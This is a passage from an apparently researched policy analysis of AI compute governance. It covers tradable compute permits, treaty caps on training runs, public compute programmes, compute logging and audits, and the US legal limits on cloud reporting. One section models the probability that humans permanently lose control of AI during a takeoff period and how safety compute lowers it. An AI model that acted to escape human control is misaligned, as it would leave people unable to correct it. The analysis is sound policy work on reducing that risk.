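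The result depends heavily on the assumption that b is a fixed price from outside the model. Suppose every company is like the one above and has an allowance of 10. At a price of 0.03 they all want to sell, so the price falls to zero and each company goes back to using 10. If the regulator instead gives each company an allowance of 5, a price of 0.03 balances the market and each uses 5. Permits therefore reduce compute only if the regulator issues fewer than companies would otherwise use, and the theorem doesn't establish that the proposed formula would keep permits below that level. Because O follows a company's recent use, if all companies doubled their inference, their allowances would soon double too, unless the regulator halved B.

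In the model, a company with a large enough allowance can also end up better off than it was without the system. Companies as a group cannot, because one company's income from selling permits is another's expense. The model treats each company's efficiency as fixed, although the proposal's main purpose is to improve it. It also covers only a single year, so it leaves out banking and any temptation to use more compute now to get a bigger allowance later.

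Bornstein and Bedi exempt training from their cap because they fear that capping all compute would be harsh and unrealistic and would damage research. Inference also brings in most of the revenue at companies such as OpenAI, and they cite research that it accounts for a disproportionate share of AI's emissions. They estimate that OpenAI alone uses around 10^27 FLOP a year to answer queries. These are good reasons if the aim is to save energy, but the registry would be of little use for finding large training runs, because a developer could train the largest model in history without any allowances. Companies that ran short of allowances would also have a reason to classify inference as training.

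### Limits that developers can't trade

People who fear a catastrophe from a single powerful model usually want a ceiling on each training run. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) presents a draft treaty that would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the lapsed US reporting threshold. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to follow safety rules, which might include outside audits and risk assessments. Governments would review the limits at least once a year and report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced chips.

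In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that has long warned about superintelligence, published a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would have access to the code and data. Smaller runs would need no permission.

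The agreement would also require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. At the effective rate used earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so developers couldn't easily break the ban with clusters small enough to escape monitoring. Governments would register the location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips, and update the register at least every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. This register would supply the chip types and locations that a permit registry can leave out.

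| Proposal | What it limits | Can companies trade? | What its records would contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph | Weighted compute for high-stakes training | Yes | Permits held and surrendered, and risk multipliers |
| AI Futures Project | Production of chips and robots | Yes | Permits to build chips, not their use |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Energy used for inference | Yes | Inference FLOP and energy efficiency |
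| Miotti and Wasil | Each AI system, at 10^24 FLOP | No | Amount and location of large groups of chips |
| Scher and colleagues | Each training run, at 10^24 FLOP | No | Chip register, plus code and data for runs above 10^22 FLOP |

An aggregate cap with tradable permits doesn't limit the size of individual training runs, as a ceiling does. Under the 4 × 10^26 cap in the earlier example, one developer with a multiplier of 1 could buy every permit and train a single model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The same compute would be enough for 400 runs of 10^24 FLOP, none of which would exceed either treaty's limit. If the biggest models are also the most profitable, trading will tend to produce the single large run.

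Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training. They therefore limit compute instead, and set the limit well below the level they consider dangerous. They compare it with the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the US and the Soviet Union limited each underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons. That treaty hindered work on bigger warheads without limiting the number of tests. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, adds that rivals can verify a limit more easily if it is hard and unambiguous. A multiplier that depends on an evaluator's judgement has neither quality, so rivals would find it more difficult to verify.

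A regulator could combine the two approaches by letting developers trade permits but forbidding any single training run above a ceiling. The US did something similar with sulphur dioxide. Power plants could trade permits, but they had to obey local air-quality limits however many they held.

Some American legislators want permits that only officials can grant. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* reports that a new department would license advanced development and could adjust the threshold over time. Each permit would authorise a particular activity, so a developer that didn't need one would have no permit to sell.

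### Harm per tonne and harm per FLOP

Carbon trading works partly because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever factory emits it, so the regulator can ignore who trades with whom. The same isn't true of FLOPs if models become dangerous only when their training compute passes certain thresholds. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each might all be harmless, while one trained with 10^26 might be able to help someone build a biological weapon. In that case, moving permits from ten small developers to one large one would increase the danger without changing the total compute.

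Compute is also a poor guide to the risk from any one model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says compute can be measured, predicted before training and checked by outsiders, but advises against using it alone. Different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute, and training compute doesn't reflect how widely people use the result. Developers are also shifting compute from training to inference, where a finished model can work longer on each problem, and a cap on training compute wouldn't limit inference compute.

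Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and describes permits as one layer of regulation among several, alongside incident reports and rules for particular uses. The multiplier could also address part of the problem if it rose with the size of the run. Suppose a developer needed one permit for each FLOP up to 10^26 and three for each FLOP beyond that. A run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would then need permits for 4 × 10^26, the entire cap. But a regulator would need to know roughly where the danger begins to set such a schedule, and with that knowledge it could simply limit runs to that size.

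### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if the cap stayed at 4 × 10^26 FLOP, after two years developers could train a model that would take 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP today. To hold capability steady, the regulator would have to cut the cap to about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP after one year and 4.4 × 10^25 after two.

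Under a carbon cap, a steelmaker that learns to produce more steel per tonne of carbon dioxide leaves the climate no worse off, but a developer that learns to get more from its compute can build more capable AI, which is what a safety regulator wants to limit. A permit price would speed up these efficiency gains by giving developers another reason to economise on compute. Bornstein and Bedi point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which developed unusually efficient models while US export controls restricted its access to chips. They consider this a success, but it should concern anyone who wants to cap capability.

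Proponents usually reply that regulators can tighten the cap, as the EU did with carbon. Miotti and Wasil assume that the limits will have to fall, so their treaty requires yearly reviews. But carbon regulators have lowered their caps by a few per cent a year, and a cut of two-thirds every year would be far harder to sustain politically. Algorithmic progress is also uneven. The transformer design that modern language models use may alone have cut the compute needed by a factor of seven. Scher and colleagues conclude that limits on compute can't last without restrictions on research into better algorithms, which would be much more intrusive than a permit market. A cap that loses force over time may still be worth having for proponents who only want to slow developers down and make them pay for safeguards.

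### What the EU's carbon market went through

The EU opened its carbon market in 2005. Regulators issued too many permits at first, and the price crashed. Permits from the first trading period also expired when it ended, so surplus ones became worthless. The EU later tightened the cap, and Christoph reports that emissions from the industries it covers have since fallen by roughly 47%. A deep recession and subsidies for renewable energy also reduced emissions, so the permit price explains only part of the drop. The main lesson Christoph draws is that the market survived a bad start.

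A compute regulator could easily set its first cap too high, as happened with carbon. It would have to rely on developers' own figures for past and planned use, and developers who wanted plenty of permits would have a reason to exaggerate. Requiring compute sellers to report for a year or two beforehand would give the regulator independent figures. The mistake might matter less than it did for carbon, though. If the compute used for notable models keeps doubling every six months, a cap four times too high will start to limit use within a year.

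Carbon markets have also suffered from questionable offsets, which are credits for cutting emissions somewhere outside the system. Christoph's plan to let countries recognise one another's audits could create a similar weakness, because developers would have a reason to get evaluated in the most lenient country.

### Hoarding and free permits

A company can profit from permits that it never uses. Suppose a newcomer expects to earn $100 million from a run of 10^26 FLOP, and an established developer would lose $150 million in profit if the newcomer's model reached the market. The established developer will pay up to $150 million for the permits, so it outbids the newcomer and leaves the permits unused. It could try the same with chips, but manufacturers would respond to the higher price by making more, whereas the cap fixes the number of permits.

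The registry would at least show who was holding idle permits. The regulator could then limit how many each company may hold, reserve some for newcomers, or let unused ones expire. The drawback of expiry is that companies can't save surplus permits for later, which would otherwise support the price. Surplus permits in Europe's first emissions trading period became worthless for this reason.

Established developers would gain most under grandfathering, which allocates free permits according to past compute use. If permits for 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million, a regulator that gave away the whole cap of 4 × 10^26 FLOP would give $400 million worth of permits to companies that already use a lot of compute. An auction would bring that money to the government, but startups would then have to pay for permits as well as chips. Bornstein and Bedi expect free allowances to help small companies, which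 could sell what they don't need, but under their formula a company with little past use would get a small allowance.

Séb Krier, a critic of Plan A, objects that capping compute "creates state-administered scarcity rents", meaning profits that exist only because the government has restricted supply. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that AI companies wouldn't get all the profits and that the plan would significantly reduce what they earn. Auctioning the permits makes this plausible, since bidders would pay the state much of the scarcity value, but it wouldn't help people who would have used the compute that the cap rules out.

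### Lobbying over multipliers

A lower risk multiplier would save a developer a lot of money. If Y plans to use 2 × 10^26 FLOP and permits for 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million, every 0.1 off its multiplier saves it $20 million. Y could earn the reduction by improving its security, or it could try to get it by hiring lawyers and finding a sympathetic evaluator. The regulator could make the second route harder by publishing a fixed formula, choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from auction revenue. Developers would then lobby over the formula, but they would have to do it in public.

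Christoph answers such worries by pointing to banks, which have to hold capital in proportion to the riskiness of their assets. Bank regulators face the same difficulties with measurement and gaming, and he concludes that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all." But before the 2008 financial crisis, banks needed very little capital for top-rated mortgage securities, and the sellers of those securities paid the agencies that rated them. Banks bought large amounts of these securities and lost heavily on them. A multiplier that was too low could likewise draw compute towards the models that evaluators had misjudged.

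Bank regulators can also examine a loan that already exists, whereas a compute regulator has to set the multiplier before anyone can test the model. If X trains with 2 × 10^26 FLOP at a multiplier of 0.8 and evaluators then decide the multiplier should have been 1.5, X needs permits for another 1.4 × 10^26, which may not be on sale. The regulator can fine X or forbid it to release the model, but only after the model has been trained.

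## The case for allocating compute by declared purpose

Auctions and permit markets give compute to whoever will pay the most. Supporters of public compute programmes object that price measures ability to pay, not value to the public. They want officials or expert reviewers to award some compute for stated uses.

Suppose 1,000 H100s are auctioned for 90 days of use, which would cost about $5.1 million at the rental price used earlier. An advertising company expects to earn $7 million from them. A university group wants to use them to develop a way of catching AI models that deceive their users. The method might save the public $50 million, but the group will publish it for free, and its grant is only $500,000. The advertising company wins the auction because the people who would benefit from the university group's method aren't bidding.

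The government could give the group money to bid for compute, but somebody would still have to ask what each group planned to do before deciding which ones deserved the money. Sastry and colleagues include this kind of steering among the possible uses of allocation, calling it "differentially advancing beneficial AI development".

Such programmes also fill the gap in ordinary purchase records, because applicants have to state a purpose before they get any chips.

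### From proposal to final report

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024, with Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among its partners. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that it is becoming permanent. In September NSF announced an operations centre, which it says will run the application portal and coordinate the organisations that supply the machines. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run the operations centre. Bruch (2026), writing for the San Diego center, gives the usual justification that ambitious research may need more than a single laboratory or university can afford.

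A researcher applies with a three-page proposal. Reviewers decide within two weeks on start-up awards, which give up to three months on a single machine or service. Full research awards last 12 months, and reviewers consider applications for them monthly, according to the grant-search service Granted AI.

The projects NAIRR has approved vary a lot. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes one at Northeastern University that lets researchers examine how large language models process information internally, which could help with safety. Another project received a start-up award for KnotGym, a simulated environment for spatial reasoning, which might help someone build a more capable model. NAIRR supports AI research in general, so its reviewers don't have to separate work that helps with safety from work that makes models more capable.

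NAIRR has templates for progress and final reports on the compute it gives to university classes. In a notice that Granted AI reproduces, NAIRR says these reports keep the suppliers engaged, provide feedback and help it "highlight your project successes". Those are sensible reasons to ask for a report, but a report written for those purposes won't necessarily show that a class used its compute for something other than its declared purpose.

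The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme, which awards time on some of the world's fastest supercomputers, reviews proposals more thoroughly. Researchers anywhere in the world can apply, and peer reviewers assess the proposals over four months, according to OLCF (2026), the supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Staff also check whether the applicant's software can make good use of the machine. Winners receive a fixed amount of machine time, submit quarterly reports, and can lose some of their time if they leave too much unused. The centre can easily enforce the rule on unused time because it measures usage anyway. Those measurements would reveal a stalled project, but not one that was using its time for work other than what it had proposed.

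In Europe, the EuroHPC AI Factories give start-ups and small companies free computing time on public supercomputers, with a light check for small requests and a fuller review for large ones. The UK's AI Research Resource also awards time based on written proposals. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips.

India uses competitive bidding to set the price of compute and purpose review to decide who gets a subsidy. For the IndiaAI compute portal, which opened in 2025, the government invited cloud companies to bid to supply each type of chip and asked the other bidders to match the lowest price. Users apply with a description of their project, and the government pays up to 40% of the compute cost for those it approves. Even with the full subsidy, an approved user would pay about $3 million of the $5.1 million for the 1,000 H100s in the earlier example. That gives applicants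 a reason not to ask for more than they need, but it would exclude the university group with its $500,000 grant.

### Can reviewers pick the right projects?

Economists who favour markets doubt that a committee can know which projects are worth most. A 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, supports this doubt. The organisers sent 166 papers to two separate committees, and each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. Reviewers of compute proposals have to judge work that hasn't started, which is probably harder than judging finished papers.

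But the committee can work without a perfect ranking. It can reject the clearly weak proposals, give small awards to many of the others, and then give larger awards to those that make progress. NAIRR's three-month awards could work this way. The committee also only has to do better than a market in which the university group has no chance of getting compute, which seems achievable for research that mainly benefits people outside the market.

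A harder problem is that applicants write what reviewers want to read. If a programme favours safety, a group that mostly wants a better coding model will describe its project as research on reliable code. Wording three pages carefully takes little effort when the reward is $5.1 million worth of chips. Small first awards help with this too, since a group that misdescribes its work gains little before its first report. The signed statement also creates a risk for the applicant, because an investigator can later compare it with the code on the machine, though technical data may not always settle whether the description was false.

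Review can be slow. INCITE's takes four months, twice AWS's whole booking window for reserved machines. If algorithms improve at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by about 30% in that time, so the applicant's original request would already be too large. NAIRR's two-week reviews show that a programme can decide much faster, at least when it is awarding small amounts and can tolerate some mistakes.

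The programmes are also small compared with frontier AI developers. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* puts NAIRR's total capacity at roughly 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, and says the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators. If the capacity figure is a peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 3,800 H100s, and all of NAIRR, running at 40% of peak, would need about two years to reach 10^26 FLOP. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

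Much useful research doesn't need a frontier training run, though, and governments can make larger awards when they want to. In 2025 India awarded the start-up Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months, enough for about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP at the effective rate used earlier, or about a quarter of the lapsed US reporting threshold. Epoch AI thinks the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so there was plenty for governments to rent.

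Still, no public programme of this size changes what frontier developers do with their own chips. Some researchers therefore want rules for allocating compute by declared purpose to apply inside those companies.

### Dividing a frontier developer's compute

The think tank IFP proposes that policymakers specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute from that research to serving customers, building new applications or making further automation safer.

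The economist Li Gan asks how large such a shift should be and who should give up the compute in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Gan models one developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers during an 18-month "takeoff period", in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts. In the model, at full speed, capability research gets 50% of the compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%, and the probability that humans permanently lose control of AI is 75%.

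A regulator wants to reduce that probability but faces two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the value they would have received during the takeoff period, and no advance in capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake.

Suppose the extra safety compute comes entirely from customers. Gan assumes that the value of their compute rises with its square root, so a customer share of i gives them √(i/0.45) of their original value. The regulator can let this fall to 0.885:

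i = 0.45 × 0.885² ≈ 0.352

Customers keep 35.2% of the compute, capability research keeps 50%, and safety research gets the remaining 14.8%, nearly three times as much as before.

Safety knowledge grows more slowly than safety compute. Gan assumes that half of it comes from experience that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use, and that the other half rises with the square root of safety's share. The rate of learning, relative to full speed, is therefore

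½ + ½√(14.8/5) ≈ 1.36

So almost three times the compute produces knowledge only 36% faster. This still matters, because each unit of knowledge reduces all later danger by the same proportion. By month 18, knowledge has reduced the danger to 12% of what it would have been without safety research, compared with 21% at full speed. The probability of catastrophe over the whole period falls from 75% to 57.7%.

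| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, more safety work early | 50% | 25.8%, later 5% | 24.2%, later 45% | 52.1% |
| Capability research pays, constant shares | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

Doing the safety work early is better because the knowledge then protects against more of the later danger. Customers also lose less from an early cut, since the models are weaker and the developer has fewer chips. With twelve stages instead of two, the best rule Gan found starts by giving safety more than a third of compute and reduces the probability to 51%.

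Taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but it also keeps the developer at each dangerous level for longer and delays the finished system. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of its compute, and the total stock of chips keeps growing, so halving capability research's share delays the finished system by only 4.1 months.

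Whether customers alone should give up compute for safety depends mainly on how much compute they can use once capability research ends and frees its chips. If they can then use more than 63.5% of all compute, they lose a lot from a delay, and they lose less by giving up compute for safety themselves. If they can't, capability research should contribute as well. The last row of the table assumes that customers can never use more than 45%.

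These probabilities aren't forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and sets the productivity of safety research to match the group's judgement that a more cautious approach would reduce that probability to 40%. If the starting probability is 25%, early safety work reduces it to 14%, and the 63.5% threshold stays the same.

Other assumptions can reverse the conclusion about where extra safety compute should come from. If capability research starts with more than 64% of compute instead of 50%, the extra should come from research, however much compute customers can use. Gan finds from Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of the year went to something other than paying customers. If all of that were capability research, it would exceed the threshold, but the 73% also includes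 free users and other internal uses, so research's share may be below 64%.

### Checking the split

Gan assumes a regulator that can see how the developer uses its compute, but real regulators can't, and companies may not keep suitable records themselves. Gan quotes Anthropic as saying that it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord to monitor their models and have independent auditors assess their controls, but Gan notes that the accord reserves no compute for safety research.

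Voluntary promises have been hard to check for the same reason. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far, over the next four years, to research on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team doing this research in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who had led it, said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

Anthropic argues that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). In September it estimated that about 6% of its research compute had gone to safety in one week of July. It calls this estimate conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). It also cautions that some safety research depends more on human expertise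 than on compute (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*).

The estimate rests on only one week of data, 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), and Gan describes the underlying labels as best-effort. One large training run in that week could have lowered safety's share considerably. News reports also disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni takes it as safety's share of the research that AI itself carried out, while EconoTimes takes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such measures, which would be more useful than another week of the company's own labels.

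A proper audit would need much better records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips. For a research job, the log would record the GPU-hours, chip type, time, owner, code, datasets and any AI agent that started the job. For inference, it would also record whether the output was used for training. Software and staff would classify each job, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In the paper's examples, capability work takes 66% of compute without a slowdown and 20% with one.

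The company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 "non-capabilities" projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a fifth of the compute with that label really went to capability work, the chance that the sample included none of it would be 0.8^30, or about 0.1%. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be 55%. So the sample would probably expose a large deception but could easily miss a small one. It also works only if readers can recognise capability work from a description the company wrote.

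Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would work against a company determined to cheat, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is small compared with a cut from 66% to 20%, but as large as the safety share that Anthropic reported. A regulator could then verify a ceiling on capability research much more reliably than a modest minimum for safety research.

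### Safety work that also advances capability

Even an honest company with complete logs would have trouble classifying some of its work. Training a model on human feedback, for example, can make it both less likely to give harmful answers and more useful to customers. Anthropic counts work as capability research if it serves safety and capability equally, which suggests that work that mostly serves safety counts as safety even if it also improves capability. Dean and Larsen would count anything that improves capability as capability work. The same company could therefore have a lower safety share for the same week under Dean and Larsen's rule than under Anthropic's.

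Gan's results suggest that whether safety compute also advances capability matters more than uncertainty about how productive safety research is. Gan tests rules that a regulator fixes in advance, under 13 assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten cases where safety compute doesn't advance capability, the chosen rule's catastrophe probability is within 0.28 percentage points of the lowest that a fully informed regulator could have achieved with the same kind of rule. In the other three, the gap is as large as 5.9 points when the extra safety work comes at customers' expense. The safety work brings customers better models sooner, so they lose less than the regulator expected. The regulator could therefore have moved more compute to safety without exceeding its limit on customers' losses.

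The choice of definition also affects which research a company does. Under a 20% ceiling on capability work, Dean and Larsen's strict rule would make mixed projects compete with pure capability research for the same chips, and a company might drop the mixed ones first. A looser rule would protect them but also give every team with a capability project a reason to find a safety benefit in it.

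## The case for limiting what buyers must disclose

An order for compute contains much of what a rival would want to know about a developer's next model, so developers have commercial reasons to resist broad reporting duties. Civil-liberties groups also oppose these duties, mainly because they worry about how governments would use the records and who might steal them.

### What a bid gives away

Suppose a developer bids for 32,000 H100s from 1 March to 29 May, all or nothing, at up to $2.80 an hour per GPU. A rival who saw the bid could calculate, as an overseer would, that this is enough for about 10^26 FLOP. The all-or-nothing condition suggests one big training run. If the run ends in late May, the new model will probably be on sale before the end of the year. The bid covers 69 million GPU-hours, so the developer is prepared to spend up to $194 million on rent.

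The rival could even estimate roughly how much data the model was trained on. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (a number adjusted during training) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. If the rival guesses that the model uses 500 billion parameters for each token, dividing 10^26 operations by (6 × 5 × 10^11) gives about 33 trillion tokens. The guess about parameters could easily be wrong by a factor of three. But xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has argued in court that the number of tokens in its training data is a trade secret, according to Mondaq's *XAI Challenges California's Training Data Transparency Act*.

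With this information, the rival could release its own model sooner, sign up customers before the developer's model appeared, or bid for the same chips in March. The seller could profit too. At the $2.35 an hour used earlier, the developer would pay about $162 million. If chips were scarce and the seller knew the most the developer would pay, it could hold out for $2.79 an hour and collect another $30 million.

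A reservation doesn't include a maximum price, but it gives the dates, the number of chips and usually the region. A foreign intelligence service that obtained these details and wanted to steal the model would know when and roughly where to look. The training report in the 2024 US proposal would have helped the service more, because the report also described any recent security breaches and how the customer protected its model.

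Much of this information loses its value once the model is on sale, so it matters how long a record stays secret as well as who can read it.

### Objections to the US cloud rule

Richard Salgado, formerly of Google, and Robert Litt, once the top lawyer for US intelligence, raised the most serious legal objection to the training reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in January 2024 to require. Salgado and Litt (2024) pointed out in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* that the 1986 act seemed to forbid those reports.

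The Stored Communications Act protects the customers of any company that offers computer storage or processing to the public. The company needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to give the government a customer's records, unless the customer consents or a narrow exception applies, such as an imminent risk to life. The proposed rule defined a cloud provider in nearly the same way as the Act defines a protected service. The Commerce Department relied on a 1970s law that gives the president emergency economic powers, but courts normally prefer a later, specific law to an earlier, general one.

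Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) notes that under the Act, investigators could still get most compute records with a subpoena, though records of IP addresses might need a court order. But investigators would have to ask about particular customers, whereas under the rule, reports would have come in automatically. Congress could solve this problem by adding an exception to the Act. Laws that make developers report on themselves, as in the EU and California, avoid it because the Act restricts only what providers hand over.

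Other objections concerned people who will never train a large model. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies, told the department that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone. It also thought the definition of cloud services was vague enough to cover blog hosting. Visitors to the US can get driving licences, so a licence doesn't prove that someone is a US person. The Center for Democracy & Technology expected providers to ask for passports or green cards and keep copies to show auditors. It wanted the rule to require providers to destroy the copies promptly, because providers' customers include journalists and dissidents.

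The records on foreign customers would have included the date, time and IP address of every login. Someone who obtained them could learn where a dissident had been working. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) warns that such collections attract hackers and government demands for data. Governments don't always keep records safe either. In 2015, US officials disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people from a federal personnel agency.

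Even Microsoft, an early supporter of KYC for AI, wanted the department to cut what it called "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). The *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (CCIA, 2024), from a group of trade associations, asked the department to separate the AI reports from the identity checks. That was sensible, because the evidence on the two differs. A presidential advisory committee had concluded in 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American servers. Hackers need only a few servers and can rent them with stolen identities, whereas renting 32,000 chips under a false name is much harder.

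Allied governments had their own worries about the American plans. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes a report to President Macron in which French AI experts warned that the plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". A French developer might reasonably not want to tell Washington when its next model would be ready. Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information under agreed rules. American cloud companies would confirm that a customer had reported but wouldn't routinely send Washington details of the training run.

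The remote-access rule of November 2026 raises a similar problem between companies, since chip suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has Chinese-owned customers. A cautious supplier may want to see the whole customer list, although a yes or no would answer the question. Data centres that want to protect their customers' names could ask the Bureau to accept an independent auditor's answer. The National Law Review gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

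### What the US Constitution might allow

A new statute could remove the conflict with the Stored Communications Act, but it would still have to satisfy the Constitution. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that the government can probably require providers to report objective quantities, such as how much compute a customer used and for how long, but would have much more trouble requiring them to judge what a model could do or to open encrypted data.

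Lu begins with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. A search by a private company is covered only if the company is acting as the government's agent. Courts have considered this in cases about images of child sexual abuse. US law requires online companies to report such images when they find them but doesn't require them to look. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google wasn't a government agent when it chose to scan its customers' files. By the same reasoning, a cloud company could report a training run that it already knew about. If a law required the company to inspect customers' training data, which the big providers don't do now, the company would probably become the government's agent.

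The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no such expectation for the phone numbers they dial, because they give the numbers to the phone company, which records them for its own business. Lu thinks the same applies to GPU-hours and payment details. Customers have a stronger claim to privacy in their training data, particularly if they have encrypted it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers keep their own encryption keys, and offer "confidential computing", which is designed to hide data even from the provider while the chips process it. Some courts have compared encrypted files to the contents of a closed container, which police normally need a warrant to open.

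The law professor Orin Kerr disagrees, arguing that encrypting a text is like translating it into a foreign language, and that the Fourth Amendment has never stopped the police from trying to understand a text they already have. Lu cites the reply that encryption is more like a lock, because nobody can work out a good encryption key from general knowledge the way they could work out a translation. She also notes that the Supreme Court has become more protective of digital records since Kerr wrote in 2001. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it protected location records held by mobile-phone companies. No court has settled the question for encrypted data in the cloud.

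*Carpenter* may also limit what the government can learn from quantities. Phone companies collected the location records in that case for business too, but the Court thought they revealed too much about people's lives. A monthly total of GPU-hours is unlikely to raise a similar concern, but a second-by-second log of every chip's activity might, since it could reveal how a developer trains its models. The comparison with dialled phone numbers therefore becomes less safe for a government to rely on as the measurements get more detailed.

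Lu's other argument is based on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts generally let the government require companies to disclose uncontroversial facts, as long as the burden isn't excessive. The number of chips a customer rented for 90 days is such a fact. But whether a model could help with cyberattacks is partly a matter of opinion, and the provider may have no way to find out.

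| What the provider must supply | Fourth Amendment | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours, dates, payment details | Probably unprotected | Probably allowed, as routine facts |
| A judgement about what the model could do | Depends on whether the provider has to search the customer's data | Courts may apply a stricter test |
| Encrypted data or code | Probably protected | A duty to write decryption software is probably unlawful |

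The last entry is the least certain. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone, and Apple argued that the government couldn't make it write the software to do so. The FBI found another way in, so the courts never decided. Lu argues that a cloud company's encryption code expresses its public commitment to privacy, and that forcing the company to write a way around that code makes it contradict itself. But many courts distinguish code that communicates ideas from code that only performs a function, and a decryption tool looks functional. The Fourth Amendment seems to protect encrypted data better.

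Lu's distinction would have applied differently to two parts of the 2024 proposal. Requiring a report of the expected operations and dates would probably have been constitutional, but the duty applied only to models with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, so somebody had to judge those capabilities. A threshold based only on FLOP would avoid that judgement. Lu acknowledges that the system may be less useful if regulators receive less information.

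### What supporters of reporting can answer

Supporters can accept most of this and still have a workable scheme, since a FLOP threshold requires only information about quantities of compute. They can also point out that developers tend to overstate how much of their business is secret.

xAI sued over a California law, AB 2013, that has required developers since January 2026 to publish a summary of the data used to train their models, including its approximate size. xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation and compelled it to speak. On 5 March a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had relied on generalisations and hadn't shown what was special about its own, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published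 their summaries.

The judge ruled only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that an appeals court heard the case on 18 November and hadn't published a decision ten days later. But AB 2013 requires disclosure to the public, including rivals, and a developer would find it harder to argue that a confidential report to one agency destroys a trade secret.

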